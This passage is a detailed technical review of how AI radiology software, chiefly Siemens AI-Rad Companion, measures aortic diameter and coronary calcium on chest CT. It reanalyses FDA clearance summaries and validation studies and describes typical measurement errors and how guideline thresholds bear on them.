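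Marques dos Santos and colleagues report a kappa of 62% for abnormalities of the spine, but this figure is the percentage agreement. The software and the panel agreed on 216 of 348 patients (62%), and chance alone would give about 60%. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is about 0.05 when calculated from the paper's table. The same correction lowers emphysema from 66% to 0.31 but leaves the aorta at 0.97.

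This arithmetic is worth redoing for any study that gives the counts. The Bolzano study, which tested a Spanish company's package called xAID, reports a specificity of 1.3% for emphysema, but its counts give 98.7%. The software flagged 6 of the 90 patients, and a sensitivity of 33.3% means that 5 of those were among the 15 with emphysema. That leaves one false alarm among the 75 patients without it. The study's discussion repeats the 1.3% figure and calls for a better algorithm, but the software's real weakness was that it missed 10 of the 15 cases.

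### What the US clearance files contain

The FDA first cleared AI-Rad Companion's heart and aorta module in September 2019 (file K183268). According to the FDA summary on Innolitics, Siemens measured the aorta at nine places in 193 patients and found a mean absolute error of 1.6 mm (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 1.7 mm). The error ranged from 0.9 to 2.4 mm depending on the place. The summary does not describe the readers who supplied the reference. For calcium, it reports a logarithmic correlation of 0.96 in 381 patients.

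That correlation is with an older Siemens calcium program, cleared in 1999, not with expert readers. It shows that the two programs rank patients in much the same order. It would not reveal whether both had counted the same calcified heart valve as coronary calcium, and it would still be 0.96 if one program gave twice the volume of the other.

The comparison with an older program comes from the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to an existing one, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must leave the new device at least as safe and effective. For the aorta, the predicate was a Siemens program for planning heart valve procedures. That program located only the plane of the aortic root. The 2019 module added the other measuring positions and replaced the older segmentation method with deep learning.

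Clearance means the FDA accepted the company's evidence of equivalence for a stated use. It does not establish that a 2 mm error is small enough for a decision about surgery, that patients do better when their doctors use the software, or that the results hold on scanners and image types Siemens did not test.

The 2019 version was then the predicate for the April 2023 clearance. Siemens had added 267 annotated scans to the training data, and the largest MAE at any of the nine places fell from 2.4 to 2.2 mm. The confidence intervals overlap, so the improvement may be due to chance. Both files report 193 patients in the aorta test, probably the same ones. Reusing a test set makes versions easy to compare, but the test is less independent if the developers know how the last version did on those patients.

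At the widest points of the ascending and descending aorta, 91.9% of the software's measurements fell within ±3.51 mm, the normal range of disagreement between radiologists. The figure would be about 95% if the software agreed with the radiologists as well as they agreed with each other.

The 2023 summary also gives an average Dice coefficient of 0.924 for the outline of the aorta in 315 patients. Dice measures how much two outlined areas overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. It is a weak check on diameter. If the software draws a 32 mm circle around an aorta 30 mm wide, the diameter is 2 mm too large, but the Dice coefficient is still 0.94.

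The calcium algorithm did not change, and the 2023 file contains no new test of it. Siemens ran no clinical tests of the new features, so the evidence comes from stored scans rather than from doctors using the software in their work.

### Tests of the whole package

Two independent hospitals compared most of AI-Rad Companion's findings with expert opinion. Radiology Business reported that Yacoub's team ran a prototype on scans without contrast from 2019. The Portuguese team ran version VA22B on randomly selected scans of adult outpatients from January 2021, with and without contrast. Each cell in the table below gives sensitivity, then specificity.

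| Finding | Software (Yacoub) | Original reports (Yacoub) | Software (Marques dos Santos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | 81%, 67% | 74%, 97% | 69%, 65% |
| Dilated aorta | 96%, 81% | 26%, 100% | 99%, 99% |
| Coronary calcium | 90%, 100% | 75%, 95% | Not tested |
| Lung nodules | 93%, 82% | 98%, 100% | Not calculated |
| Vertebral changes | 100%, 64% | 100%, 100% | 47%, 64% |

The emphysema results are similarly disappointing in both studies. The Portuguese team chose its cut-off, 0.5% of the lung volume, to get the best results from the patients it was studying, so even these figures are probably slightly better than the same cut-off would give in new patients.

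Specificity for the aorta was 99% in the Portuguese study and 81% in Yacoub's. The study design probably explains much of the gap, though the newer software version and contrast may also contribute. The Portuguese panel judged the software's own outlines, and the team left out two of the nine measuring positions, including the aortic root, where the heartbeat blurs ordinary scans most. For scans without contrast, 81% is the safer figure to plan with.

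Cardiothoracic specialists wrote the original reports and are unlikely to have lacked the skill, so the 26% for those reports may partly reflect deliberate omissions.

The nodule row has a gap because the Portuguese panel did not look for nodules that the software had missed, so the number of missed nodules is unknown. The panel reviewed up to six marks per patient, 1,003 in all, and accepted 677 as real nodules. Of these, 468 were clinically relevant, which is fewer than half of the marks reviewed.

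The emergency study from Munich has a similar limit. Rueckel and colleagues mainly reviewed findings on which the software and the original report differed, so an abnormality that both missed would go undetected. The study can show how often the software was right when it flagged something the report had left out.

In Munich, the software was right about the aorta in 34 of 35 patients (97%). That is far better than the 45% that Pradella and colleagues found in Basel, also with a Siemens prototype, or the 43% in *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, where two lead radiologists at an English NHS trust checked the discrepancies flagged by another company's software. All the Munich scans had contrast timed for the aorta, and the cut-off for enlargement was low, at about 36 mm in the middle of the ascending aorta. The resident therefore had to confirm many mild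 enlargements, with the software's measurement in view. Only one of the 34 patients had an ascending aorta wider than 45 mm.

The software did worse on other findings. It reported coronary calcium in 99 of the 105 patients, and the reviewer confirmed it in 35. The scans used contrast and no ECG gating, so this result mostly reflects running calcium detection on images it was not designed for. Of the 37 vertebral fractures that only the software flagged, 13 were plausible. The radiologists had found 19 fractures that the software missed. The software also marked 81 lung lesions that were not in the reports. The reviewer confirmed 64 of them, but only three, in two patients, needed follow-up.

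Siemens funded research in the Munich department and employed one of the study's authors. The paper nevertheless reports the false alarms openly, and it provides useful evidence about a difficult setting because it included consecutive patients.

### A validation published in full

Rao and colleagues published their program and the detailed results from its FDA submission. The program measures the abdominal aorta, so its accuracy is not direct evidence of how accurate AI-Rad Companion's thoracic measurements are, but the published results show how much a short clearance summary leaves out.

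The team decided in advance that the program would pass if its mean absolute error (MAE) was no more than 2.0 mm. A pilot study suggested that 29 patients would be enough to test this, but the team used 258, from four institutions, so that it could also analyze subgroups. The overall MAE was 1.58 mm (confidence interval 1.38 to 1.80 mm), and the program measured 0.5 mm too low on average.

The MAE was higher on scans with contrast (1.89 mm) than on those without (1.29 mm). On the 15 scans taken below 100 kVp it was 3.09 mm, well above the pass mark. In its summaries, Siemens describes performance as "consistent" across scanner makers and slice thicknesses but doesn't give the error for each group, so a hospital cannot check whether the error is larger on its own kind of scan.

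Small groups can also make a program look worse than it is. The bone density program detected 50% of the cases on scans made with certain less common Toshiba kernels, but the confidence interval runs from 1.3% to 98.7%, which fits one detection in two patients. A hospital with those scanners can't tell from this result whether the program would perform poorly.

The authors also excluded 39 patients from their main analysis because the program did badly on them. These patients had an endograft, a fabric-covered tube that surgeons place inside the aorta, and their MAE was 3.96 mm. Excluding patients after seeing the results is less concerning than usual here because the authors report the error and the approved use excludes anyone who has had surgery on the abdominal aorta. A hospital can download the program and test it on its own scans of other patients before deciding whether to use it.

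## Measuring the aorta: method, accuracy and typical errors

The aorta leaves the heart at its root, rises as the ascending aorta, turns backwards through the arch and runs down beside the spine as the descending aorta. Software has to measure its width on a cross-section at right angles to the vessel's course, which changes direction along most of its length. Most of the software's errors come from getting that angle or the edge of the vessel wrong.

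### How the software arrives at a diameter

AI-Rad Companion first searches for six landmarks: the aortic root, the centre of the arch, the three arteries that branch off the arch, and the coeliac trunk. Siemens trained it with deep reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent starts at a random point in the scan, moves in steps and receives a reward when it reaches the landmark. Over many runs, the agent learns to use the surrounding anatomy to choose which way to move.

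In *Artificial Intelligence Provides Accurate Quantification of Thoracic Aortic Enlargement and Dissection*, Fink, Yacoub and colleagues (2024) tested an algorithm that works in much the same way. Three of the authors were Siemens employees. The algorithm's landmarks were 4.5 mm from the correct points on average. An error of that size can matter at the root, where the width changes quickly, but hardly matters halfway down the descending aorta, where the width changes little from one centimetre to the next.

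Next, in the segmentation step, a neural network marks the voxels that belong to the aorta, within a region that the software places using the root landmark. Siemens Healthineers trained this network on more than 1,250 scans, with and without contrast. For Fink's algorithm, human readers needed two to four hours to outline the aorta in each training scan, and a radiologist then checked the result. The network in Fink's algorithm gives every voxel a probability of belonging to the aorta, and a cut-off turns the probabilities into an outline. Where the edge of the vessel is faint, a small change in the cut-off can probably move the outline by a millimetre or so.

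The software then draws a centreline through the middle of the outlined vessel and uses it, together with the landmarks, to place nine measuring planes at right angles to the vessel. They follow the 2010 American guidelines:

1. the sinuses of Valsalva, three bulges in the root just above the aortic valve
2. the sinotubular junction, the slight waist where the root becomes a tube
3. the middle of the ascending aorta
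4. the start of the arch
5. the middle of the arch
6. the start of the descending aorta
7. the middle of the descending aorta
8. the level of the diaphragm
9. the abdominal aorta just above the coeliac trunk

In each plane, the software casts rays from the centreline to the edge of the outline. Each pair of opposite rays gives a diameter, and the software reports the largest one. If the outline bulges into a neighbouring vessel at one point, the reported diameter therefore increases, but a dent of the same size usually does not change it because another diameter is then the largest.

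### The two planes of maximum width

An aneurysm, a marked local widening of the aorta, may lie between two of the nine positions. The software therefore looks for the widest part of the ascending and descending aorta separately. It calculates the cross-sectional area at each point along the centreline, picks the point with the largest area, and reports the largest diameter there.

The largest area and the largest diameter can be in different places along the aorta. A round section 44 mm across has an area of about 1,520 mm². An oval section of 47 by 39 mm has an area of about 1,440 mm², so the software would choose the round one and report 44 mm. However, one small bump has less influence on the choice of plane when the software uses area, because area depends on the whole outline.

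The search in the ascending aorta runs only from the sinotubular junction to the start of the arch. A patient whose aorta is wide only at the sinuses can therefore have a normal "maximum ascending diameter", and the widening appears only in the first of the nine measurements. Neither search covers the middle of the arch.

### Why a tilted plane gives too large a number

A cut straight across a round tube gives a circle, but an oblique cut gives an oval. If the tube has diameter $d$ and the plane is tilted by an angle $\theta$ from the correct position, the long axis of the oval is

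$$d_{\text{measured}} = \frac{d}{\cos\theta}$$

while the short axis is still $d$. An aorta 40 mm wide measures 40.6 mm at a tilt of 10°, 42.6 mm at 20° and 46.2 mm at 30°. Small tilts are harmless, but a tilt of 30° can turn a mildly wide aorta into one that needs follow-up. The area grows by the same factor, so a badly tilted plane is also more likely to be chosen as the widest.

*Assessing the Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Segmentation Algorithm* (Artzner, Bongers and colleagues, 2022) tested a prototype that reported both the largest diameter and the diameter at right angles to it. If the two differ a lot in the ascending aorta, which is normally close to round, a tilted measurement plane is a likely reason. The comparison is less useful at the sinuses because the aortic root is not round.

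### Size thresholds and the software's categories

Doctors repeat the scan at intervals once the aorta reaches a certain width, and consider surgery at a larger width. The 2022 American guideline recommends surgery for an aneurysm of the root or ascending aorta at 55 mm in patients without symptoms, and describes it as reasonable from 50 mm when an experienced team operates. The 2024 European guideline also uses 55 mm as its main threshold and allows earlier surgery when the operative risk is low. Both set lower thresholds for some inherited conditions that weaken the aortic wall, such as Marfan syndrome. Artzner and colleagues put the risk of a tear or rupture at about 3% a year above 55 mm and 7% above 60 mm.

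Surveillance starts earlier. Pradella and colleagues used thresholds of 45 mm for the first four measuring positions and 40 mm for the rest, roughly the sizes at which they would expect follow-up scans. The 2022 American guideline suggests a second scan after 6 to 12 months and, if the aorta is stable, further scans every 6 to 24 months, depending on its size and the cause of the widening.

AI-Rad Companion sorts each diameter into one of four severity categories, based on the average and standard deviation (SD) of normal diameters in the 2010 American guidelines. The millimetre ranges below are approximate, because they use the averages from the Basel scans that the software classed as normal.

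| Category | Rule | Mid-ascending aorta | Mid-descending aorta |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to average + 2 SD | Up to 44 mm | Up to 34 mm |
| II | Above average + 2 SD | 44 to 54 mm | 34 to 40 mm |
| III | More than 1.5 times the average | 54 to 55 mm | 40 to 55 mm |
| IV | 55 mm or more | 55 mm or more | 55 mm or more |

In the ascending aorta, category II covers almost the whole range from slight widening to the threshold for surgery, while category III spans only about a millimetre. Patients at 45 mm and 52 mm fall into the same category, although an experienced team might already operate on the second. Clinicians should therefore act on the diameter and use the category only to decide what to look at first. Users of the US version cannot change the category limits.

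### How far expert readers differ

An error of 2 mm matters little if two experts would differ by as much. Hamelink, de Heide and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of an AI-based algorithm for measurement of the thoracic aortic diameter*, had 90 scans measured again and found an average difference of 1.4 mm between readers. This is consistent with the results from the Siemens readers described earlier, for whom 95% of differences fell within about 3.5 mm. Alexander, Ikonomidis and Akerman (2024), in *New Directions in Diagnostics for Aortic Aneurysms*, conclude from earlier studies that radiologists' measurements on chest CT are usually imprecise by up to 3 to 4 mm.

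Studies differ on where the aorta is hardest to measure. At the start of the arch, Hamelink's readers differed by 0.9 mm on average, less than elsewhere. Artzner's two radiologists agreed least at that position, with an ICC of 0.879, compared with 0.958 in the middle of the ascending aorta. Artzner and colleagues suggest that their readers sometimes included part of an artery branching off there. If so, a clearer measuring rule would remove much of the disagreement. Fink's two readers agreed closely (ICC 0.97), even though one had 13 years of experience and the other had two. This may be because both started from the same automatic edge-detection tool and corrected its output where necessary.

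### Accuracy in ordinary and diseased aortas

Three studies report the spread of the differences between AI-only and manual measurements. In one of them, *Evaluating the Performance of a Convolutional Neural Network Algorithm*, Monti, van Assen and colleagues (2022) tested a prototype of AI-Rad Companion on images from 15 scanners made by three manufacturers.

| Study | Scans | Bias | 95% of differences |
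|---|---|---|---|
| Hamelink | 229 low-dose scans without contrast, about a third with an aorta of 40 mm or more | None | Within 4.0 mm |
| Monti | 233 mixed scans, 71% with an aneurysm, dissection or earlier repair | −1.5 mm | Within 8.0 mm of the bias |
| Fink, with contrast | 98 scans of patients with a widened aorta | −1.3 mm | −9.8 to 7.2 mm |
| Fink, without contrast | 97 scans of the same group | 1.5 mm | −7.8 to 10.8 mm |

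In Hamelink's participants, who came from a Dutch population study, the software's measurements differed from a human reader's by 1.3 mm on average, about as much as two readers' measurements differed from each other. The exception was the start of the arch, where the average difference was 2.0 mm, about twice that between readers.

The range was about twice as wide in the other two studies, in which most patients had a diseased or repaired aorta. An ascending aorta that the software measures at 50 mm might be from 46 to 54 mm if Hamelink's range applies, but from the low 40s to nearly 60 mm if Fink's overall range does. Patients close to surgery have diseased aortas, so the wider range is safer to assume for them.

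Fink's results were better for the ascending aorta alone than overall, with a bias of 0.3 mm and limits of agreement from −5.3 to 5.9 mm. In the descending aorta, the software measured 3.0 mm too low on average, with limits from −12.7 to 6.7 mm. Yet the ICC was slightly higher in the descending aorta (0.94) than in the ascending aorta (0.92), because the patients' descending aortas varied more in size. The paper's description of the agreement as "excellent" in every subgroup is based on the ICC, which does not show that the software was less accurate in the descending aorta.

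Artzner and colleagues tested their prototype on 122 patients in Tübingen. About half had a chest scan during four days in February 2020, and the team added the rest because they had particular diseases or an earlier repair. Two radiologists measured every aorta without seeing the software's results or each other's. The ICC between the software and the average of the two readers was at least 0.961 at every position, higher than the lowest ICC between the readers. Averaging two readers removes some of their random error, so this result does not mean the software is more reliable than a radiologist. The largest discrepancies were 4.7 to 4.9 mm, all in patients without aortic disease.

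Artzner's study found no significant difference between the software and the readers and concluded that they are equivalent. This does not follow, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in this kind of test, as they do in the bias. Monti and colleagues also found no significant difference in maximum diameter, although some individual measurements were off by 8 mm or more. The small discrepancies in Artzner's study are better evidence of equivalence than the significance test.

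### Finding a dilated aorta

The most direct test of everyday use comes from a hospital in Bath, England. In *Assessing the role of an artificial intelligence assessment tool for thoracic aorta*, Graby, Harris and colleagues (2023) ran AI-Rad Companion on 210 consecutive ECG-gated scans of the aorta, scans of 29 patients taken immediately before and after contrast, and 197 routine chest scans. Siemens supplied the software for free, but the team ran the study independently.

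On the gated scans, agreement with specialist cardiothoracic radiologists ranged from an ICC of 0.76 to 0.92, depending on where the aorta was measured. Agreement was good in the middle of the ascending aorta, but at the root the limits of agreement exceeded the team's acceptable maximum of 5 mm.

On the routine scans, the software had a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 77% for a dilated aorta. It missed almost one dilated aorta in four, so a normal result does not rule out dilatation. The Portuguese study found a sensitivity of 99%, but its panel judged the software's outlines. Sensitivity cannot be calculated from the Basel study because nobody checked its normal results.

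Specificity in Basel was not far below the 99% in Bath, even though more than half of the Basel alarms were false. Pradella and colleagues included only scans with a normal aorta in the original report, so true dilatations were rare. The 552 false alarms came from nearly 17,800 scans without a confirmed dilatation, which gives a specificity of about 97% if all the unchecked aortas were normal. If 25 of 1,000 such patients had a dilated aorta, as in Basel, the Bath figures would produce about 19 true alarms and 10 false ones, so about one alarm in three would be false even at 99% specificity.

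In Basel, one radiologist with three years' experience in cardiovascular imaging reviewed all 1,004 alarms using the software's pictures. The results suggest that alarms raised at a single position deserve more suspicion, because 60% of those scans had no true dilatation, compared with 33% when the software flagged three positions. A dilated ascending aorta is usually wide at several neighbouring positions, whereas an outlining error may affect only one. Alarms were also false more often in women (70%) than in men (53%), probably because fewer women have an aorta that exceeds the same fixed cut-off.

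### A newer program and the effect of contrast

In *Automated Aortic Quantification Based on Artificial Intelligence*, Hong, Tzeng and colleagues (2026) tested DeepAorta, a free program they had built from open-source tools. It uses TotalSegmentator to outline the aorta, then adds a centreline and cross-sections. All 190 patients were scanned once with contrast and once without in the same session, so their aortas had no time to change between scans.

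In the 134 patients with hand-drawn outlines, the widest part of the aorta averaged 38.3 mm when measured by hand. The program's average was 40.6 mm with contrast and 42.3 mm without. The contrast scans had 1 mm slices and the others 3 mm slices, so slice thickness may explain part of the difference between the two program averages. The ICC for the maximum ascending diameter was 0.986 with contrast and 0.945 without. These values seem too high for average errors of 2 and 4 mm, unless the team used a form of the ICC that ignores a constant offset.

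The team reported that the program had a sensitivity of 97% with contrast and 94% without. They chose the cut-offs for these figures to suit the same patients, which partly compensates for the program's tendency to measure too high. A hospital that applied a fixed 40 mm cut-off to the raw diameters would get more false alarms. The team also excluded 29 patients with a pronounced aortic dissection, so the test doesn't show how well the program works for such patients.

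Fink and colleagues, who also had both kinds of scan for each patient, found a similar shift. Their algorithm gave a median of 42.9 mm without contrast and 40.3 mm with it. This is probably because the outline includes the vessel wall only on scans without contrast, where blood and wall look almost the same. Contrast makes the blood much brighter than the wall, so the outline follows the inside of the vessel.

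The overlay does not reveal this difference, because in both cases the outline follows the visible edge. A clinician has to know whether the patient had contrast, particularly when comparing scans from different years. Manual measurement has the same difficulty, but a reader can largely overcome it. In *Evaluation of clinical performance of artificial intelligence-assisted measurement of thoracic aortic diameter*, AI-assisted measurements on non-contrast scans of 79 patients differed from manual measurements on contrast scans by 1.1 mm on average, and fully manual measurements on non-contrast scans differed by 1.0 mm.

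The effect of contrast on overall reliability is less clear. In Basel, alarms were more often correct on scans with contrast, but Monti and colleagues list contrast among the factors that made agreement worse. Patients with dissections or repairs usually have contrast, and their aortas are harder to measure, which may explain Monti's result.

### Where the errors occur and what the overlay shows

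The Basel alarms show how the problem varies along the vessel. A scan with alarms at several positions appears in several rows.

| Position | Scans flagged | No true dilatation |
|---|---|---|
| Sinuses of Valsalva | 556 | 54% |
| Sinotubular junction | 196 | 39% |
| Mid-ascending aorta | 414 | 40% |
| Start of the arch | 48 | 44% |
| Middle of the arch | 105 | 60% |
| End of the arch | 68 | 53% |
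| Mid-descending aorta | 27 | 74% |
| Lower descending aorta | 40 | 65% |
| Above the coeliac trunk | 34 | 85% |

The normal size of the aorta explains the last row. Above the coeliac trunk, it averaged 25 mm in the normal group, so a reading above 40 mm there is more likely to be a mistake than a very large aneurysm.

On a scan without ECG gating, the heartbeat can make the wall of the aortic root appear double, and the software may then outline the outer edge. A reader can see the double wall on the original slice but can't tell from the overlay which edge is right, so a diameter close to a threshold needs a gated scan. But gating does not prevent every error. The errors beyond 5 mm in Bath occurred on gated scans, and eight of the nine alarms on gated scans in Basel were false.

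The other main problem at the root is a tilted measurement plane. In one Basel patient, a 93-year-old woman, the software misplaced the centreline, which tilted the plane through the sinuses and made the diameter too large. This error is usually visible in the 3D rendering and the side view, where the measuring line crosses the vessel at a slant.

The sinotubular junction is a short waist where the aorta starts to curve. A plane set slightly too low cuts through the wider sinuses, and a tilted plane can cross the waist on one side and a sinus on the other. The reader should check that the plane crosses the narrowest part just above the sinuses. A small shift along the vessel is hard to see in the cross-section alone, because the outline may fit the wall perfectly at the wrong level.

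On CT without contrast, the ascending aorta has almost the same brightness as the large vessels it lies against. In an 82-year-old woman in Basel, this made the outline too wide and the measured diameter too large. Switching the overlay on and off makes it easy to spot an outline that extends several millimetres into a neighbouring structure.

The software sometimes gives no diameter for the middle of the ascending aorta. Eight of the nine single measurements missing from Artzner's study were there, in the segment where the team found aneurysms most often. A reader who sees a blank at this position should measure the diameter by hand.

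**The arch.** The outline can extend into one of the arteries that branch off the arch, and unusual anatomy makes this more likely. A 75-year-old man in Basel had an aberrant right subclavian artery, where the artery to the right arm branches off the far end of the arch instead of near its beginning. The software drew the outline wrongly there and reported a dilated arch. On the overlay, such an error appears as a corner or bulge pointing towards the branch. Hong's program also performed worst in the arch on scans without contrast.

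**Dissection.** In a dissection, blood enters the wall of the aorta through a tear and forms a second channel, the false lumen, beside the original one. The width that matters for rupture risk usually includes both channels. Artzner's prototype measured them together when blood flowed through both. If the false lumen had filled with clot, it measured only the original channel, so the result was too small.

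This error is dangerous because the table may show a normal diameter. On a contrast scan, the reader can recognise it by a grey crescent of clot outside the software's outline. Without contrast, the clot and the blood may look alike. In Fink's study, the algorithm measured 1.6 mm too low on average in patients with a dissection and 1.1 mm too low in those without. The limits of agreement were about equally wide in both groups, perhaps because many patients without a dissection had undergone a repair.

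Fink's algorithm also detected 37 of the 42 dissections. AI-Rad Companion reports only diameters for the aorta, so normal results do not exclude a dissection.

**Earlier repair.** Surgeons may replace part of the aorta with a fabric tube or place a covered stent inside it. In Fink's study, the limits of agreement were wider with a repair (−11.2 to 7.8 mm) than without one (−7.7 to 6.0 mm). After a stent repair, the old aneurysm remains around the stent, and doctors need to know whether it is still growing. If the software outlines the stent instead of the old wall, it measures the wrong structure. This error is usually easy to see on the overlay because the metal frame is bright and the old wall lies outside it. Artzner and colleagues found no such errors, but they included only ten patients chosen for a stent repair.

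**Disease next to the aorta.** Enlarged lymph nodes or fluid around the heart can touch the aortic wall and hide its edge. Artzner and colleagues deliberately included ten patients with each condition, and neither condition led to a wrong measurement. However, no errors in ten patients is still compatible with a failure rate of about one in four. If a node or fluid lies against the aorta, the reader should check the automated outline along that side, particularly on a scan without contrast.

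## Measuring coronary calcium: method, accuracy and typical errors

On a scan without contrast, calcium is easier to find than the edge of the aorta because it is much brighter than the soft tissue around it. It is harder to tell whether a bright spot lies in a coronary artery or in something next to one. The arteries are also only a few millimetres wide and move with every heartbeat, so an ordinary chest CT often blurs the deposits.

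### Agatston score and calcium volume

Cardiologists have used the Agatston score since the 1990s. To calculate it, a reader or software marks every coronary deposit of at least 130 HU in each slice of the scan, then multiplies the deposit's area in that slice by a weight that depends on its brightest point.

| Peak brightness | Weight |
|---|---|
| 130 to 199 HU | 1 |
| 200 to 299 HU | 2 |
| 300 to 399 HU | 3 |
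| 400 HU or more | 4 |

The score is the sum over all deposits and slices, with $A_i$ as the area in square millimetres and $w_i$ as the weight:

$$\text{Agatston score} = \sum_i A_i \times w_i$$

A 10 mm² deposit with a peak of 210 HU scores 20. If motion blur lowers the peak to 190 HU, the weight drops from 2 to 1 and the same deposit scores 10.

To measure calcium volume, the software multiplies the number of calcium voxels by the volume of one voxel, without the Agatston score's density weights. A 10 mm² deposit in a single 3 mm slice therefore measures 30 mm³ whatever its peak density. Patel and Williams (2026), in *Coronary artery calcium score*, note that volume depends less on slice thickness and reconstruction than the Agatston score does, but that it ignores density and has less evidence behind it.

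Motion can still change the measured volume. Suppose a 10 mm² deposit of 300 HU lies in tissue of 40 HU, and motion smears it evenly over a larger area in one 3 mm slice.

| Smeared over | Brightness | Agatston score | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm² (no motion) | 300 HU | 30 | 30 mm³ |
| 20 mm² | 170 HU | 20 | 60 mm³ |
| 30 mm² | 127 HU | 0 | 0 mm³ |

The first amount of blur doubles the volume but lowers the Agatston score by a third. With slightly more blur, the deposit's attenuation falls below 130 HU and the deposit disappears from both measurements. Real blur is less uniform, but the direction of the error is just as hard to predict.

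### Agatston scores from scans without gating

The standard Agatston protocol uses ECG gating, non-overlapping 3 mm slices, a tube voltage of 120 kV and filtered back projection. An ordinary chest scan may differ on all four. Slice thickness alone can greatly change the score, because a program that doesn't correct for it adds the area of a 6 mm long deposit twice with 3 mm slices and six times with 1 mm slices.

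Siemens Healthineers reports only a volume for this reason. Other companies still calculate Agatston scores from ungated scans, including Riverain Technologies with ClearRead CT CAC. According to the company's figures in AuntMinnie's *Riverain highlights ClearRead CT CAC clinical results*, the software agreed with radiologists in 96% of cases and with a paired gated scan in 90%.

The best evidence for ungated scores comes from *Predictive Value of Coronary Artery Calcium Score From Nongated Chest CT Scans* (Verghese, Trujillo and colleagues, 2026). The study included 2,472 people who had a gated and an ungated scan on the same day (AuntMinnie, *Nongated CT scans can predict heart disease risk*). A core laboratory scored both scans. The scores had a correlation of 0.961 on a logarithmic scale and predicted heart disease about equally well. People with an ungated score of 300 or more had about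 five times the risk of coronary heart disease of people without calcium.

This supports using ungated scores to sort people into risk groups, but a single patient's score can still be well off. *Prevalence and clinical implications of coronary artery calcium scoring* (Osborne-Grinter, Ali and Williams, 2024) pooled earlier comparisons of gated and ungated scans. Of 3,021 patients with calcium on the gated scan, 129 (4.3%) had none on the ungated one. Of 685 patients with a gated score above 400, 44 (6.4%) scored between 100 and 399 on the ungated scan. An ungated Agatston score is therefore more useful as a rough band than as an exact number.

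### How the software decides what is coronary calcium

AI-Rad Companion measures calcium in five steps:

1. A neural network outlines the heart.
2. The software marks every voxel of at least 130 HU inside that outline as a candidate. These include calcium in the valves and the aortic root, metal and noise as well as coronary calcium.
3. A second neural network classifies each candidate. One part of it examines a small piece of the image around the voxel, together with a map of where coronary arteries usually run. The other part uses the voxel's position within the heart. The network combines the two into a yes or no.
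4. The software adds up the volume of the accepted voxels.
5. It compares the total with a set of cut-offs and assigns a category.

In *Automatic coronary calcium scoring in chest CT using a deep neural network*, Van Assen, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested a version with two more safeguards. It used an outline of the aorta to exclude calcium in the aortic wall, and it discarded clusters of 5 mm³ or less as noise. If a voxel measures 0.7 by 0.7 by 1 mm, a deposit needs at least 11 voxels to count.

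Siemens trained the classifier on 1,261 gated heart scans, where the arteries are sharp, and then refined it on 500 ungated chest scans. Annotators had labelled the bright voxels in these scans as coronary calcium or something else, and radiologists had checked the labels.

### The same volume can fall into different categories

Siemens gives two sets of cut-offs in its white paper. It derived the default set from a lung cancer screening study, while van Assen's team used its own cut-offs.

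| Category | Siemens default | Van Assen |
|---|---|---|
| I | Below 10 mm³ | Below 5 mm³ |
| II | 10 to 99 mm³ | 5 to 249 mm³ |
| III | 100 to 499 mm³ | 250 to 999 mm³ |
| IV | 500 mm³ or more | 1,000 mm³ or more |

A patient with 200 mm³ of calcium is in the third category under the default limits and the second under van Assen's. The default limit of 10 mm³ for category I allows for noise, so a patient with 8 mm³ of real calcium gets the same category as one with none.

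Doctors now use a patient's calcium category to choose treatment. The 2026 American guideline on blood lipids, reproduced in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), gives targets for LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls.

| Calcium finding | Main target for LDL cholesterol |
|---|---|
| Agatston 1 to 99, and not unusually high for the patient's age and sex | 30–49% lower, and below 100 mg/dL |
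| Agatston 100 to 999 | At least 50% lower, and below 70 mg/dL |
| Agatston 1,000 or more | At least 50% lower, and below 55 mg/dL |
| Mild calcium found by chance on another CT | As for 1 to 99, with a moderate-intensity statin |
| Moderate or severe calcium found by chance | At least 50% lower, and below 70 mg/dL, with a high-intensity statin |

Under the guideline, a target below 55 mg/dL is also reasonable for scores of 300 or more. The guideline allows calcium found by chance to be graded by eye or by a validated AI algorithm. However, Patel and Williams point out that no randomised trial has yet shown that acting on such findings prevents heart attacks.

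The recommended statin dose therefore changes between mild and moderate, a boundary that one set of cut-offs places at 100 mm³ and the other at 250 mm³. The lower figure fits Van Assen's own data better. In the 17 patients with an Agatston score of 101 to 400, the software's median volume was 120 mm³, and about three quarters had less than 187 mm³. Most of them would count as mild under a 250 mm³ limit, although the guideline recommends intensive treatment at that Agatston score. Seventeen patients are too few to fix a limit, but a hospital should check which set its software uses before linking the categories to treatment.

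### Agreement with a radiologist and with dedicated heart scans

Van Assen and colleagues, several of whom worked for Siemens, tested AI-Rad Companion on two groups of patients from one hospital. In the group of 168 consecutive patients with ordinary chest scans, a cardiac radiologist with 19 years' experience graded the calcium by eye.

| Radiologist's grade | Software: none | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
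|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (66 patients) | 60 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild (53) | 7 | 44 | 2 | 0 |
| Moderate (25) | 0 | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| Severe (24) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 20 |

The 2 in the second row follows from the paper's totals. Siemens's reprint of the table has a 0 there, which leaves two patients out.

The software's grade matched the radiologist's in 138 patients (82%), with a kappa of 0.74, and was never more than one grade off. The two disagreed between none and mild in 13 patients, and between mild and moderate in 8. Under the 2026 guideline, these 21 patients, about one in eight, could get a different recommendation from the software's grade than from the radiologist's. Disagreements between moderate and severe would not change the recommended statin intensity, which is the same for both grades.

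Agreement would probably be lower in new patients, because the team based its cut-offs on the median volume in each of the radiologist's grades, apparently in these same 168 patients.

The other group consisted of 95 patients who had both a chest scan and a gated heart scan, half of them with the two scans within about six months of each other. The team left out patients with pacemakers or poor images. The software's calcium volumes correlated at 0.921 with the Agatston scores from the gated scans, but it put only 67 patients (70%) in the correct risk band out of five. It found calcium in 49 of 54 patients who had it and none in 36 of 39 who did not. These counts leave out two of the 95 patients.

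The paper also reports that the software wrongly gave only three patients (3%) a result of zero. Siemens repeats this figure, but it doesn't fit the paper's other results. The software found calcium in 49 of the 54 patients who had it, so it missed five. Its median volume was also zero in the seven patients listed with an Agatston score of 1 to 10, so at least four of them must have had a result of zero. If five is correct, about 12% of the patients whom the software classed as free of calcium (5 of 41) actually had some. Most of the missed deposits were very small.

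### The Bath study: accuracy after a quality check

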